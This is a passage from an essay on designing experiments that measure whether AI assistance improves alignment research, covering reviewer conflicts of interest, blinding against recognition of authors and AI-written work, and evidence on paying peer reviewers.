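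The amount of bias that justifies excluding reviewers with conflicts of interest falls quickly as studies grow, because more ratings reduce noise but not bias. With ten times as many ratings, an extra 0.3 points from these reviewers per AI-assisted output would be enough.

Even for the small study, though, the calculation leaves out a good reason for exclusion. It treats a bias in a predictable direction as no worse than random error of the same size, but readers will consider it worse. If a panel that includes the company's employees finds that AI assistance improves alignment research, anyone who doubted it beforehand can dismiss the finding, and the employees can't prove that they were fair. Perceived conflicts matter here because a study that might influence how much safety research a company hands to its own models has to persuade sceptics. That may justify losing 21 ratings.

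Li's estimates favour keeping close reviewers, but she also sees long-term drawbacks in doing so. In the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), she worries that a clubby field puts off newcomers, particularly minorities and people at less central institutions. In Love's *When the Experts Are Biased*, she adds that researchers who expect a biased review may put less effort into their work from the start. Her study of funding decisions could not measure either effect. In an experiment, authors who expect the AI company's staff to mark down unassisted work may likewise put less effort into it.

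Strict exclusion doesn't fully achieve its purpose. If Teplitskiy and colleagues are right about schools of thought, removing former co-authors still leaves a panel on which some reviewers share the authors' outlook and others don't. Teplitskiy and colleagues recommend recruiting reviewers from different professional networks, which a rule about co-authorship doesn't ensure.

### Shadow evaluations, where the graders wrote the original papers

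Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, instead chose the most closely involved reviewers they could find. In what they call a shadow evaluation, they gave an AI agent the central question of a paper that was not yet public, then asked the paper's own authors to grade the result as if it were a conference submission.

They did this for two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. One, co-written by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, was about whether the "personas" of language models can be broken down into traits and controlled by changing the models' weights. The other, co-written by researchers at the University of Toronto, was about how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become unreliable because the data have changed. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for calls to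 the AI model, and a separate computing allowance for experiments.

The personas paper scored 2 out of 6 ("Reject") and the tabular-data paper 1 out of 6 ("Strong Reject"). The graders rated their confidence 4 and 5 out of 5. They were impressed by the literature reviews and by the agents' handling of hundreds of hours of computing, and thought the initial hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. But the agents dropped the promising hypotheses after small, weak tests and wrote up negative results. In the tabular-data paper, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would work.

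Kirgis and colleagues had several reasons for using the original authors as judges. The authors had spent months on the exact question, so they could assess in detail whether the agent had made progress. A blind conference reviewer has a few hours, may not know the topic, and might miss that a finding is wrong or old. A developer can also send many AI-written papers to blind review and report only the acceptances. If researchers start delegating whole projects to AI agents, they will judge the results much as these authors did. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents couldn't find the answers online.

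The drawback was that nothing was blinded. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own approach because they had already answered the questions themselves. They were also co-authors of the evaluation. One of them, Stephan Rabanser, belonged to the core team that ran the study, had co-written the original tabular-data paper, and reviewed the agents' work. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence, and that this could have affected both the design and the interpretation. OpenAI provided credits for a later run with its own model.

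These conflicts are serious, and they can't cancel out between conditions because no human-written paper went through the same grading. Still, they are unlikely to explain the rejections. An AI reviewer that the agents consulted on their drafts never recommended acceptance and raised many of the same objections as the humans. Both papers also exceeded the conference's page limit, which would have disqualified them before review. The exact scores are less certain. The AI reviewer mostly returned a "Weak Reject", milder than either human verdict, and another AI tool recommended accepting early drafts. That gap could reflect bias in the human graders, excessive leniency in the AI tools, or both. For better papers, near the acceptance threshold, a gap of that size could decide the outcome, so unblinded grading by the original authors would be much less convincing.

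The design allowed for only two papers because each one needed experts on its exact question who were willing to spend days on a review. It provides the best-informed reviewer for each output, but the sample is very small.

The scores also don't show what agents can do now, because developers have released stronger models since Kirgis and colleagues published in August 2026. The two main runs used Claude Opus 4.8, and a repeat of the tabular-data question with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures. The team couldn't test Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because the company had limited the model's abilities in AI research.

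### What a study team can do

Most venues start by excluding reviewers by rule. UAI's *Conflicts of Interest*, the policy of a 2026 machine learning conference, covers people from the same institution, past collaborators, and relationships such as student and former supervisor. It identifies shared institutions from the last three years of each person's employment history. Such rules are easy to apply and hard to dispute, but in a small field they can exclude far too many people. Kirgis and colleagues' paper has 24 authors, some independent and the rest from ten institutions, and a rule against any recent co-authorship would bar each of them from reviewing the other 23. LiveCoMS, a molecular simulation journal, also has a three-year rule in its *Information for Reviewers*, but applies it leniently because its field is so close-knit. For example, having co-written a review article with many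 others need not count as a conflict.

Financial interests should not be treated as leniently. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, has rules that a study could copy almost unchanged. It takes anyone with a financial interest in an organisation off the evaluation of that organisation, and it refuses work where payment depends on the result (*Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest*, 2025). For a study of AI assistance, this means excluding employees and shareholders of the company that makes the model. Employees of competing companies are also a problem because they may have the opposite incentive.

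Disclosure doesn't shrink the pool of reviewers, and it can reveal useful knowledge. UAI asks reviewers to report if they have seen an earlier version of a paper but doesn't automatically exclude them, since they can say whether the new version is better. In an experiment, though, someone who has seen an earlier draft may also know whether AI helped to write it. Disclosure also doesn't change the scores. This limit came up when a reader asked the organisers of the Alignment Journal what they would do if AI companies offered to fund them. In a reply under MacKinlay and Riedel's *An alignment journal coming soon* (2026), one organiser wrote that the journal would need disclosures and conflict rules for those companies' papers, and that the arrangement would be "still suspect".

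The Alignment Journal may not yet have a conflict-of-interest policy. In April 2026, it listed the policy among the choices it had yet to make and noted that paying reviewers creates a new conflict, because editors might be more generous to people they know. In late October 2026, when the journal was already accepting papers from everyone, its home page still set out no conflict policy. The journal needs one for its editors as well as its reviewers, because one of its senior editors leads a team at Google DeepMind and an advisor works on AI safety at OpenAI.

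The Alignment Journal has an ombudsman role. A member of its advisory board can agree to hear complaints against the senior and managing editors, so that those editors don't judge complaints about themselves. This is a sensible safeguard for authors who believe an editor treated them unfairly. It would help an experiment less, because the person who might complain can't tell when a reviewer's favouritism has shifted a score by half a point.

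For personal ties, balancing is usually better than exclusion because it keeps knowledgeable reviewers. If a reviewer has two former co-authors in the study, one in each condition, the team can assign that reviewer both outputs or neither. If the reviewer scores both, any favouritism raises both conditions' averages and cancels out as long as it is about the same size in each. Balancing does not correct for bias from a financial stake or a public commitment to one answer about AI. A team can't exclude everyone with an opinion on automated research, but it can recruit both enthusiasts and sceptics and record who is which before the reviews begin.

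Outside panels avoid most personal ties. Going by the PLOS ONE data, outsiders may also be harsher because they are distant from every author, but that would lower scores equally in both conditions. However, they know less about what matters for alignment.

Finally, a team can label every conflicted rating in advance and report the results with and without them. This is easy and worth doing, but agreement between the two results is only weak evidence that the conflicts caused no bias. In the example, the three employees provide 21 of the 63 ratings. Under the same assumptions as before, they would have to favour AI-assisted work by about 2.7 points more than the other six reviewers for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The study would usually miss a bias of one point, which is larger than most effects researchers hope to find.

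## How reviewers recognise colleagues and AI-assisted work

Several of these safeguards depend on blinding, but in a subfield of 60 people, deleting the names from a file may not hide who wrote it or whether they used AI.

### What gives an output away

Reviewers can often identify the author from the topic alone. Many research agendas in a small field belong to one or two people, who also tend to coin their own terms and cite their own papers. Alignment researchers discuss ideas in forum posts and preprints long before they submit a paper, so a reviewer may have read an early version or argued with the author in the comments.

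Clues to AI use tend to come from the prose and from typical mistakes. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, four physicists tried to tell AI-written research plans from human ones. They suspected AI when a plan looked "too clean", cited no papers, gave its timeline in round numbers or listed tools that made no sense for the project. They took citations, odd jargon such as "blobs" and the word "we" as signs of a human. They often disagreed about what a feature meant, and one physicist guessed "AI" for a plan because he or she had already labelled two others as human.

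Recognising the author can also reveal whether the work was AI-assisted. A reviewer may know that a colleague refuses to use AI, or may notice that someone's usually clumsy English has become fluent.

### What each failure does to the result

When a team has randomly assigned authors to conditions, reviewers' recognition of them mostly adds noise, as other personal ties do. But it could also bias the comparison if AI assistance makes authors harder to recognise. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, asked AI models to name the writers of published peer reviews. The models were right about 1 to 4% of the reviews that a detector had labelled AI-written, while Claude Opus 5.5 was right about 28% of the others. Part of the gap may arise because lesser-known reviewers use AI more. If human readers have the same trouble,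 they will recognise more friends in the unassisted condition. Favouritism would then count against AI and, unlike a chance imbalance, would not tend to shrink in a larger study.

Reviewers' guesses about AI use bias the comparison directly. Suppose reviewers identify 40% of the AI-assisted outputs and mark those down by 0.5 points. The AI-assisted average then falls by 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 points, and so does the measured difference. If AI assistance improved the outputs by 0.2 points, the study would on average find no benefit.

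Reviewers will also suspect some unassisted outputs, which partly offsets this. If *m* is the mark-down, and *q*ᴬ and *q*ᵁ are the shares of AI-assisted and unassisted outputs that reviewers suspect, the measured difference shifts by *m* × (*q*ᴬ − *q*ᵁ) against AI. If reviewers in the example also suspect 15% of the unassisted outputs, the shift is 0.5 × (0.40 − 0.15), or about 0.13 points. If they suspect both kinds of output equally often, average scores fall but the difference between them doesn't change. If they mark suspected AI work up instead of down, the bias is in AI's favour.

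In the earlier example with 63 ratings, a shift of 0.2 points is less than half the typical error from noise, but with ten times as many ratings the shift would be larger than the error.

### How often reviewers recognise an author

In *Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review* (2017), Le Goues, Brun and colleagues collected reviewers' guesses about who had written the papers submitted to three 2016 conferences on software and programming languages (ASE, OOPSLA and PLDI). Authors had removed their names from their submissions. The review form asked reviewers whether they thought they knew who at least one author was and, if so, to name them. Only the conference chairs could see the answers.

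| | ASE | OOPSLA | PLDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 1,029 | 636 | 1,154 |
| Reviews with a guess | 14% | 30% | 26% |
| Reviews that named an author correctly | 10% | 26% | 19% |
| Papers on which at least one reviewer was right | 25% | 50% | 44% |

Most reviewers offered no guess, and Le Goues and colleagues conclude that anonymising papers works fairly well. Their results are less reassuring for an experiment, which needs every rating to be blind, because at two of the three conferences at least one reviewer recognised an author on about half of the papers. Reviewers who called themselves experts guessed more often, but were not clearly more accurate than those who only knew the topic. More than once, a committee member told the chairs that they had been sure another member had written a paper, and had been wrong.

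The questions were optional, so a blank could mean that the reviewer had a name in mind and kept it private. *The Role of Author Identities in Peer Review* (Shah, 2023) measured this more directly. ITCS 2023, a conference on theoretical computer science, made reviewers say whether they knew who the authors were, had a reasonable guess or had no idea. Of 361 reviews by outside experts, 90 came from people who said they knew and 76 from people who said they could guess, or 46% in total. Nobody checked the guesses, but most of the 46% said they knew. The conference let authors post their papers online under their names, which presumably explains much of this recognition.

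Some reviewers also deliberately search online for the papers they are reviewing. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022) surveyed reviewers anonymously about this at two 2021 conferences. At ICML, a very large machine learning conference, 36% of the 753 respondents said they had searched, as did 42% of the 97 respondents at EC, a much smaller conference on economics and computation. Only 16% of ICML's reviewers answered, compared with 51% at EC, and those who had searched may have preferred not to reply because searching goes against the spirit of the rules.

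None of these conferences is as small as an alignment subfield. The best hint about the effect of size comes from a second survey, in which Rastogi and colleagues asked reviewers whether they had already seen particular preprints outside the review process. Reviewers said yes 8.4% of the time at ICML, which had 4,699 reviewers, and 20.5% of the time at EC, which had 190. The two surveys differed somewhat (ICML asked about papers that people were reviewing, EC about other papers close to their interests), but Rastogi and colleagues think a smaller, closer community is the likely reason for the gap. In a subfield of 60, where people attend the same workshops and read the same forum, the figure should be even higher.

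Excluding or balancing close collaborators already deals with the people most likely to recognise an author. No alignment venue has published recognition rates, so a team has to assume a rate. The 46% from ITCS is a reasonable starting point for work on authors' usual topics. If each of three reviewers independently had a 46% chance of knowing or guessing the author, at least one would do so for 84% of outputs. The true share would be lower because, as Le Goues and colleagues found, some outputs are easy for everyone to recognise and others for nobody.

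It's less clear how much recognition changes scores. ITCS showed reviewers the authors' names after they had submitted a review, and then let them revise it. Reviewers changed the overall score in only 32 of the 451 reviews that Shah analysed, and the changes were almost unrelated to the prestige of the authors' institutions. But those reviewers had already committed themselves, and knew that someone would analyse their revisions. At WSDM 2017, a data mining conference, some reviewers saw the names from the start. According to Le Goues and colleagues, they were 1.76 times as likely to recommend papers by famous authors. Reviewers who recognise an author from clues do so while reading, when knowing the name probably does more harm than it would afterwards.

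### Recognition with the help of an AI model

A reviewer who cannot identify a paper's author can now ask an AI model. Software has been able to identify authors under favourable conditions for some years. In *Cracking Double-Blind Review*, Bauersfeld, Romero and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network on papers' text and the names in their bibliographies. It attributed up to 73% of papers correctly in sets with up to 2,000 authors, but it needed training on those authors' other papers.

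General-purpose models can identify authors without such preparation. Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, gave models a title, an abstract and five candidate names. An older open model, Qwen2.5-72B, picked the right author 42% of the time when all five worked on related topics, and 69% when the other four came from unrelated fields. Twenty graduate researchers scored 11% on the related-topics version, below the 20% expected from random guessing. They were probably judging strangers' work, so their score is weak evidence of how well people recognise colleagues.

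Desai and colleagues also removed the list of candidates. Given only the text and no web access, Claude Fable 5.2 identified an author of 46% of new natural language processing papers, excluding those a detector labelled AI-written. They also tested how much of this accuracy comes from the topic. For 34 recent papers, Opus 5.5 identified an author 12% of the time from five keywords, 53% from the title and abstract, and 76% from the full text. Self-citations helped, but the model still identified an author of 30% of the papers without them.

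A model's ability to identify a writer depends most on its familiarity with that person's writing. On Reddit, Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 69% of comments by people with more than 500 posts in a forum over the previous year, and 2% of comments by people with none. Desai and colleagues did not test alignment researchers, but many alignment researchers have years of public forum posts under their own names, which would make them much easier to recognise than a newcomer with one preprint.

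This matters only if reviewers ask a model. Gloire and Mitra argue that they are more likely to do so now that it takes seconds, and the search figures from ICML and EC suggest that many people are curious enough. The models are unlikely to refuse, since Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 refused under 2% of such requests. The study's instructions should therefore forbid reviewers to search for an output or paste it into a model, and explain why. A team can't enforce this, but a panel of nine volunteers who understand the reason will probably comply.

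### How often reviewers recognise AI work

The physicists saw 32 one-page plans for eight projects. Each project had one plan by a researcher who worked on the topic and three by different AI models from mid-2025. All the plans followed one template, and ChatGPT had corrected the grammar of the human ones. The four reviewers still identified 79% of the AI plans and 72% of the human plans. Individual accuracy ranged from 59% to 88%.

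Other experts have been worse than the physicists at recognising AI-written work. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes a study in which 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones, and another in which eight experienced surgical reviewers struggled to tell AI-written abstracts from real ones. The physicists may have done better because they could compare four plans for the same project, three of which probably resembled one another. A team can make recognition harder by giving each reviewer only one output per question, but it then loses a useful comparison.

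Si and colleagues had the most encouraging result. After a model had rewritten all the proposals in one style, experts who tried to separate AI ideas from human ones were right 50% of the time, no better than chance. But Si and colleagues describe the test as small-scale, which makes the estimate very imprecise. Ten correct answers out of 20, for example, would be compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 27% to 73%. The proposals were also short, averaging about 900 words for humans and nearly 1,200 for the AI. A finished paper is much longer, so there are more places where an odd citation or a senseless experiment could reveal the AI's involvement. The difference in length between human and AI proposals is also a clue if it survives the rewriting.

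AI-assisted work should be harder to recognise than work by AI alone, because a researcher has directed it and removed the worst mistakes. Machine detection follows this pattern. In a sample of 860 documents, Fable 5.2 detected AI prose in 97% of those produced entirely by AI, but in 81% of those where a person had supplied the ideas. No comparable figures exist for human reviewers of alignment research, so the 40% in the worked example is an assumption, though the physicists' results suggest it is low.

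### Whether suspicion changes scores

On a five-point scale, the physicists gave AI plans an average of 3.51 and human plans 3.52, even though they had recognised most of the plans. These scores are reassuring at first sight, because a dislike of AI work might have produced a gap.

However, equal averages could also hide a penalty for plans that reviewers thought were AI-generated. Reviewers suspected 79% of the AI plans and 28% of the human ones. If they scored suspected plans half a point lower, the AI average would drop by about 0.26 points more than the human average, so the AI plans would have had to be better by about that much for the averages to be equal. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* gives no scores by guessed origin, which would have been a more direct check. The reviewers also judged each plan's origin before scoring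 it, so they already had its origin in mind when they gave a score. Asking for scores first made no difference in another version, but only AI reviewers took part in it.

Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, have better evidence that suspicion can lower scores. They asked five admissions officers at a public policy school to rate up to 100 essays each, half of them probably AI-written. The officers used six-point scales to rate each essay's quality and how likely it was that AI had written it. They detected AI moderately well. Given one essay of each kind, they would have rated the AI essay as more likely to be AI-written about 70% of the time.

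Isley and colleagues then compared essays that an automated scorer had rated as equally good. Each step up the suspicion scale was associated with a quality score about 0.12 lower, or roughly 0.6 across the whole scale. After they accounted for suspicion and quality, whether AI had actually written the essay made no detectable difference. This is what one would expect if the officers were penalising essays because they believed AI had written them.

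The officers may have been reacting to something other than suspected AI use. Their suspicions weren't randomly assigned, so a dull essay could have seemed both worse and more like AI in ways that the automated scorer missed. The school had also banned AI, which gave the officers a reason to disapprove. Alignment researchers use AI constantly, and using it in a study of AI assistance breaks no rule. Some reviewers may even expect assisted work to be better. The essay results therefore make a penalty of around half a point plausible, but a team can't assume that its own reviewers will be biased in the same direction.

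### Assigned questions, embargoes, templates and rewriting

The best way to protect author blinding is to assign fresh research questions, so that nobody writes about their own agenda. Reviewers at ASE most often based their guesses about authorship on topic, which they mentioned 75 times, compared with 31 for obvious giveaways such as references to earlier work. With fresh questions, reviewers also can't find an old forum post on the same idea. However, people may rely on AI more when they know less about a topic, so the study could overstate how much AI helps them with their usual work.

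Authors should also keep the outputs private until the last review is in. This prevents reviewers from finding an output online or hearing a talk about it, but authors in a fast-moving field will not want to wait long. For papers that are already public, Rastogi and colleagues suggest giving reviewers a version with a different title and a reworded abstract. This may keep a quick search from finding the original, but it will not help if a reviewer has already read the paper.

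With few exceptions, the Alignment Journal requires every submission to be available as a preprint with the authors' names on it. This policy suits a journal that wants research to circulate quickly, but it means that the journal's ordinary reviews cannot supply author-blinded data. A team that wants to work with the journal would need a separate arrangement for the study's outputs.

A common template removes differences in layout, and the team can also design it to reduce other known clues by setting a narrow range of lengths, requiring a minimum number of citations and banning phrases such as "in our earlier work". But a template is not enough on its own, since the physicists recognised most plans despite a strict one. The team should also leave real mistakes in place. An experiment that makes no sense may reveal that AI was involved, but it is also a reason for a low score.

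Rewriting every output with an AI model does little to hide a paper's author. When Desai and colleagues had a model disguise the author's style, Opus 5.5's success rate at identifying authors fell only from 35% to 31% on papers, though it fell from about 41% to 15% on unpublished peer reviews. A paper's content can identify its author even after the wording has changed. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, reduced recognition of news writers by having a model explain which features identified them and then rewriting with those in mind. Nobody has shown that this works on research papers, where the identifying feature may be the argument itself.

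Rewriting helps hide AI prose, as Si and colleagues' test suggests, but it can't hide AI ideas. *IdeaLens* (2026) describes a detector that judges a text by its content and ignores its wording. When people retold AI-generated stories in their own words, it still flagged 68% of them, while a leading detector of AI prose flagged 8%. This test used stories and software rather than research reports and human reviewers, but a reviewer who has seen many AI-generated plans may likewise recognise the usual five steps however they are worded.

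Rewriting also poses two risks to the study itself. The first is that the model may change the content, for example by turning a cautious claim into a firm one. In Si and colleagues' study, the first author checked every human proposal for lost content, which is feasible for short proposals but much harder for a 20-page proof. The second, more fundamental risk is that rewriting gives the unassisted authors some AI assistance. If clearer writing is one of AI's main benefits, rewriting everything removes that benefit from the comparison, and the study measures only whether AI improved the substance. This may be the more interesting question for alignment, but the team should choose it deliberately.

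### Asking reviewers to guess

A team can check its blinding by asking reviewers who they think wrote each output and whether they think AI helped. It should ask only after reviewers have submitted all their scores, because the question prompts them to think about authorship. Le Goues and colleagues acknowledge that their reviewers might not have done so if nobody had asked.

Reviewers' guesses about which work was AI-assisted are hard to interpret because reviewers can use quality as a clue. Suppose AI assistance raises scores by half a standard deviation, the blinding is perfect, and reviewers guess "AI" for whatever they liked best. They would be right about 60% of the time, which over 126 independent guesses is significantly better than chance. The team would then wrongly conclude that its blinding had failed, and this error becomes more likely the more AI helps.

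At PLDI, papers were accepted more often when reviewers had guessed at an author, whether or not the guesses were right. The conference accepted 22% of papers with at least one correct guess, 25% of those with only wrong guesses, and 7% of those with no guesses. Le Goues and colleagues suggest that reviewers associated good work with well-known researchers and so were more willing to guess. It is also possible that reviewers gave higher scores to papers they believed, rightly or wrongly, came from someone famous. We cannot tell from the guesses which explanation is correct. At ASE, the acceptance rates hardly differed.

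Asking reviewers to explain their guesses helps a team tell whether blinding failed. A reason such as "it cites an unpublished draft that only her group has seen" is evidence that it did, while "it was very good" is not. The team can count the specific clues separately and ask for confidence ratings so that idle guesses carry less weight. Before the study begins, it can also test a few outputs on machine learning researchers from outside the subfield and fix whatever reveals the outputs' origin. These researchers are good enough at spotting AI prose, and using them keeps all nine reviewers available for the study, but they will miss clues that only a colleague would notice.

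If a check fails, the team should keep all the ratings and calculate how large a bias would overturn the result, rather than drop every output whose condition a reviewer guessed correctly. If reviewers take quality as a sign of AI, dropping those outputs would remove the best AI-assisted ones and the worst unassisted ones, which could hide a real benefit. If reviewers suspect AI use in 50% of the AI-assisted outputs and 20% of the others, a measured advantage of 0.6 points for AI would disappear only if they had marked suspected outputs up by two points. An advantage of 0.1 points would disappear if they had marked them up by just a third of a point.

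## What paying reviewers achieves

Most of the precautions so far add work for reviewers, who have to score several qualities separately, declare their ties, avoid search engines and explain their guesses about authorship. A careful review takes hours even without these steps, and most of the benefit goes to other people. Journal reviewers at least get some say in what their field publishes, whereas a reviewer's scores in an experiment are averaged with those of other reviewers. The work also does little for a reviewer's career. *Credit for peer review* (2018), a post on the publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen, argues that no sensible committee will care as much about someone's critiques of other people's work as about their own research.

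Paying reviewers could persuade more people to agree to review, bring reviews in sooner, make reviewers more careful, or attract different people. A payment that achieves one of these may not achieve the others.

### What alignment venues offer

ODYSSEY, the 2025 alignment conference, offered $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one, plus $100 to the reviewer who wrote a paper's public summary. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel announced beforehand that the editor would judge quality and that positive and negative reviews would earn the same. With 2.5 reviews per paper at an average of $300 each, plus one summary, each paper cost about $850 to review.

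By April 2026, the organisers had not yet paid the reviewers or asked them what they thought of the scheme. They noticed that the first reports came in promptly, but reviewers were slow to follow up after the conference. Perhaps the pay should have depended on the whole exchange with the authors. But the conference deadline could also explain why the first reports were on time.

The Alignment Journal's plans were more generous. Its pre-launch proposal was a base of $100 plus $20 per page, not counting appendices, with extra money for quality, speed and a public summary. For a 20-page paper, that gives:

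| | Standard review, one week early | Excellent review, two weeks early, with summary |
|---|---|---|
| Base pay | $500 | $500 |
| Doubling of base pay for excellence | – | $500 |
| $100 for each week before the four-week deadline | $100 | $200 |
| Public summary | – | $300 |
| Total | $600 | $1,500 |

The journal's organisers thought it reasonable to spend about $3,000 per paper on reviewers, since a typical research paper in the United States costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce, including salaries. They called the payment schedule a starting point and said they might stop paying reviewers if the effects were bad. MacKinlay and colleagues gave no rates when they introduced the journal's editors and funders shortly before it opened, so reviewers may now earn a different amount.

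Other venues pay less than the journal proposed. The Unjournal's *For prospective evaluators* offers $200 to $400 for a public evaluation of research, including $100 for promptness, and promises an average of $450 with prizes. According to Times Higher Education's *Can journals that pay peer reviewers succeed?* (2026), a psychology journal from the publisher Advances.in pays $100 per review, which it funds by charging authors £1,950 per accepted paper.

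For the study with 63 reviews, reviewer pay would total $18,900 at ODYSSEY's average rate and $31,500, before any bonuses, at the Alignment Journal's base rate for 20-page papers. It would total less than $1,600 at the $25 that Si and colleagues paid for each review of a short proposal.

### How much money helps with recruitment and speed

The best evidence on recruitment comes from a six-month trial at Critical Care Medicine, a specialist medical journal. *Effect of Monetary Incentives on Peer Review Acceptance and Completion* (Cotton, Alam and colleagues, 2025) describes how the journal switched every two weeks between offering invited reviewers $250 for a review and offering them nothing.

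| | $250 offered | Nothing offered |
|---|---|---|
| Invitations sent | 414 | 301 |
| Invitations accepted | 53% | 48% |
| Invitations that led to a finished review | 50% | 42% |
| Median time to finish | 11 days | 12 days |
| Median quality score, out of 100 | 75 | 75 |

The gap in acceptance could easily be chance (p = 0.20), while the gap in finished reviews was barely significant (p = 0.04). The second gap arose partly because 94% of the people who accepted a paid invitation delivered a review, compared with 88% of those who accepted an unpaid one. Finishing is especially important in an experiment, because a reviewer who drops out halfway can leave one condition with fewer ratings than the other.

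The extra reviews were expensive. The 414 paid invitations produced 206 reviews, compared with about 175 expected at the unpaid rate. Most of the people the journal paid would have reviewed for free, so it spent $51,500 to gain about 31 reviews, or more than $1,600 each. In *Monetary Incentives for Peer Review at a Medical Journal*, Cotton and colleagues estimate that paying every reviewer would cost the journal nearly $150,000 a year.

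If a $250 offer raised the 25% acceptance rate in the hypothetical subfield by 7.6 percentage points, as in the trial, the panel would grow from nine to nearly 12. If it raised the rate by the same proportion as in the trial, the panel would grow to between 10 and 11. Two more reviewers would help a small study, but the trial's results are also consistent with almost no effect, and alignment researchers may respond to $250 differently from critical care doctors.

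Biology Open, a journal published by the Company of Biologists, got much more dramatic results, but it changed several things at once. For a pilot in the second half of 2024, it signed up 80 reviewers in advance. EASE's *A step towards feasible payments for reviewers?* (2025) describes the two contracts the journal tried. Some reviewers received a retainer of £600 per quarter and had to review every manuscript the journal sent them, up to three. Others received £220 per manuscript.

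*Fast & Fair peer review* (Gorelick and Clark, 2025) found that the second arrangement worked better and was cheaper unless a retained reviewer got all three manuscripts. The pilot cost £50,000 to £60,000 for only 20 manuscripts, and £16,820 of that went to reviewers, so a study team that budgets only for reviewer fees could fall badly short.

Biology Open made the £220 fee standard in 2025, and Research Information's *Biology Open paid peer review model cuts times to five working days* reports the results. Reviewers accepted 67% of paid invitations and 23% of ordinary ones. Once they had accepted, they finished 98% of paid reviews and 87% of ordinary ones. At these rates, the journal needed about 1.5 invitations per finished review with the scheme and five without it. The average time to a first decision was 5.5 working days with the scheme and 37.7 without it.

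The £220 payment probably explains little of the difference in acceptance. According to Biology Open's *Fast & Fair peer review* page, applicants must answer an invitation within one working day and deliver the report within four, so people with no time to spare are unlikely to sign up. One question raised in a critique on PREreview, a site where researchers comment on preprints, was whether the journal had recruited the pilot's 80 reviewers at random from motivated volunteers or for particular expertise.

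The manuscripts sent to paid and unpaid review also differed. Gorelick (2026), in *Biology Open 2025*, explains that a paper went through unpaid review if no contracted reviewer had the right expertise, or if it had come from a sister journal that rejected it. Reviewers must have been harder to find for papers outside the contracted reviewers' expertise, whatever the journal paid.

Still, a study could easily copy the advance contracts. Unlike a journal, a study team knows in advance what topics its outputs will cover and roughly when they will arrive, so it can book reviewers before the writing starts and find out early if it has too few.

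The most informative experiment on review speed is *What Policies Increase Prosocial Behavior?* (2014), in which the economists Chetty, Saez and Sándor randomly assigned 1,500 referees at the Journal of Public Economics to four groups. One group had six weeks to submit a report, and another had four weeks. A third had four weeks and was offered $100 for meeting the deadline. The fourth was told that the journal would publish its referees' turnaround times.

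The shorter deadline sped up reviews considerably without any payment. In their summary of the experiment, Cotton and colleagues note that the journal's $100 gift card cut the median review time by eight days. Publishing turnaround times had a smaller effect, though it worked best on tenured professors, who responded less to deadlines and cash. None of the treatments much changed how many people agreed to review or how good their reports were.

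A study team can therefore get some of the benefit without paying reviewers, by setting a shorter deadline. Faster reviews also shorten the embargo on the outputs.

It is also unclear whether payment would still work if everyone offered it. *Will Paying Reviewers Ease the Peer Review Crisis?* (2026), a sceptical blog post, accepts that a fee can make reviewers feel committed but questions whether the model scales. This isn't a problem for one study with nine reviewers, but several studies in the same subfield would compete for the same 36 people, and every extra hour of reviewing would come out of somebody's research or free time.

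### Whether paid reviewers take less care

Paying reviewers could also undermine the goodwill that unpaid review depends on. Someone who used to review as a favour to the field might start to ask whether the fee is worth the trouble, and stop helping when it ends. Chetty, Saez and Sándor looked for this effect and found no sign of it: after the payments stopped, referees from the cash group were no slower than those who had been given only the four-week deadline.

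Very small payments may still be a mistake. According to a Scholarly Kitchen post, the Company of Biologists once paid reviewers $25 but stopped at their request because the money wasn't worth the paperwork. The publisher now pays more than ten times as much at Biology Open, apparently without this problem.

Critics also worry that paid reviewers will rush. Jonas Kunst, the psychologist who founded Advances.in, told Times Higher Education that the unpaid system already produces late and thin reviews. He has an obvious interest in the answer, but the trials provide little evidence for the critics' worry. Editors at Critical Care Medicine gave paid and unpaid reviews the same median score, though they assessed only 205 of the 333 reports. Biology Open's editors gave fewer low scores to paid reviews than to ordinary ones, even though the paid reviewers had only days to finish. However, those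 reviewers would have lost their fee for poor work, and the editors worked for the journal that had devised the scheme, so this trial doesn't isolate the effect of payment.

Gorelick, Biology Open's editor-in-chief, also points out that the journal accepted 33 to 35% of submissions in each of the last three years. He takes this as proof that the new system did not compromise rigour. This is weak evidence, because reviewers who approved bad papers and rejected an equal number of good ones would produce the same rate.

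All of these comparisons rely on editors' opinions or on decisions about papers. None measured whether paid reviewers caught more real errors, which is what a study team would most like to know.

### What a quality bonus rewards

Both alignment schemes try to encourage careful reviewing directly by paying more for excellent reviews. ODYSSEY paid a $200 bonus for an excellent review, and the Alignment Journal's proposal would pay a $500 bonus for one on a 20-page paper. Such bonuses work only if somebody can tell an excellent review from one that is merely impressive.

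Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, tested this at the NeurIPS 2022 conference. They took one real review of each of ten papers and wrote a longer version that was no better. To lengthen the reviews, they added the review form's headings as introductory sentences, pasted in the paper's abstract, repeated the summary in other sections and wrote out the multiple-choice answers as text. The average review grew from 268 words to 755. They then gave each of 458 experienced reviewers a paper and, at random, either the short or the long version of its review, and asked them to rate the review's quality from 1 to 7.

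The short versions of the reviews received an average rating of 3.73, and the padded ones 4.29. Padding raised the coverage ratings most, by 0.83 points on a five-point scale, although the long versions covered nothing the short ones had missed. The 124 participants who had overseen other reviewers at the conference, and so were most like editors, also rated the padded reviews 0.39 points higher.

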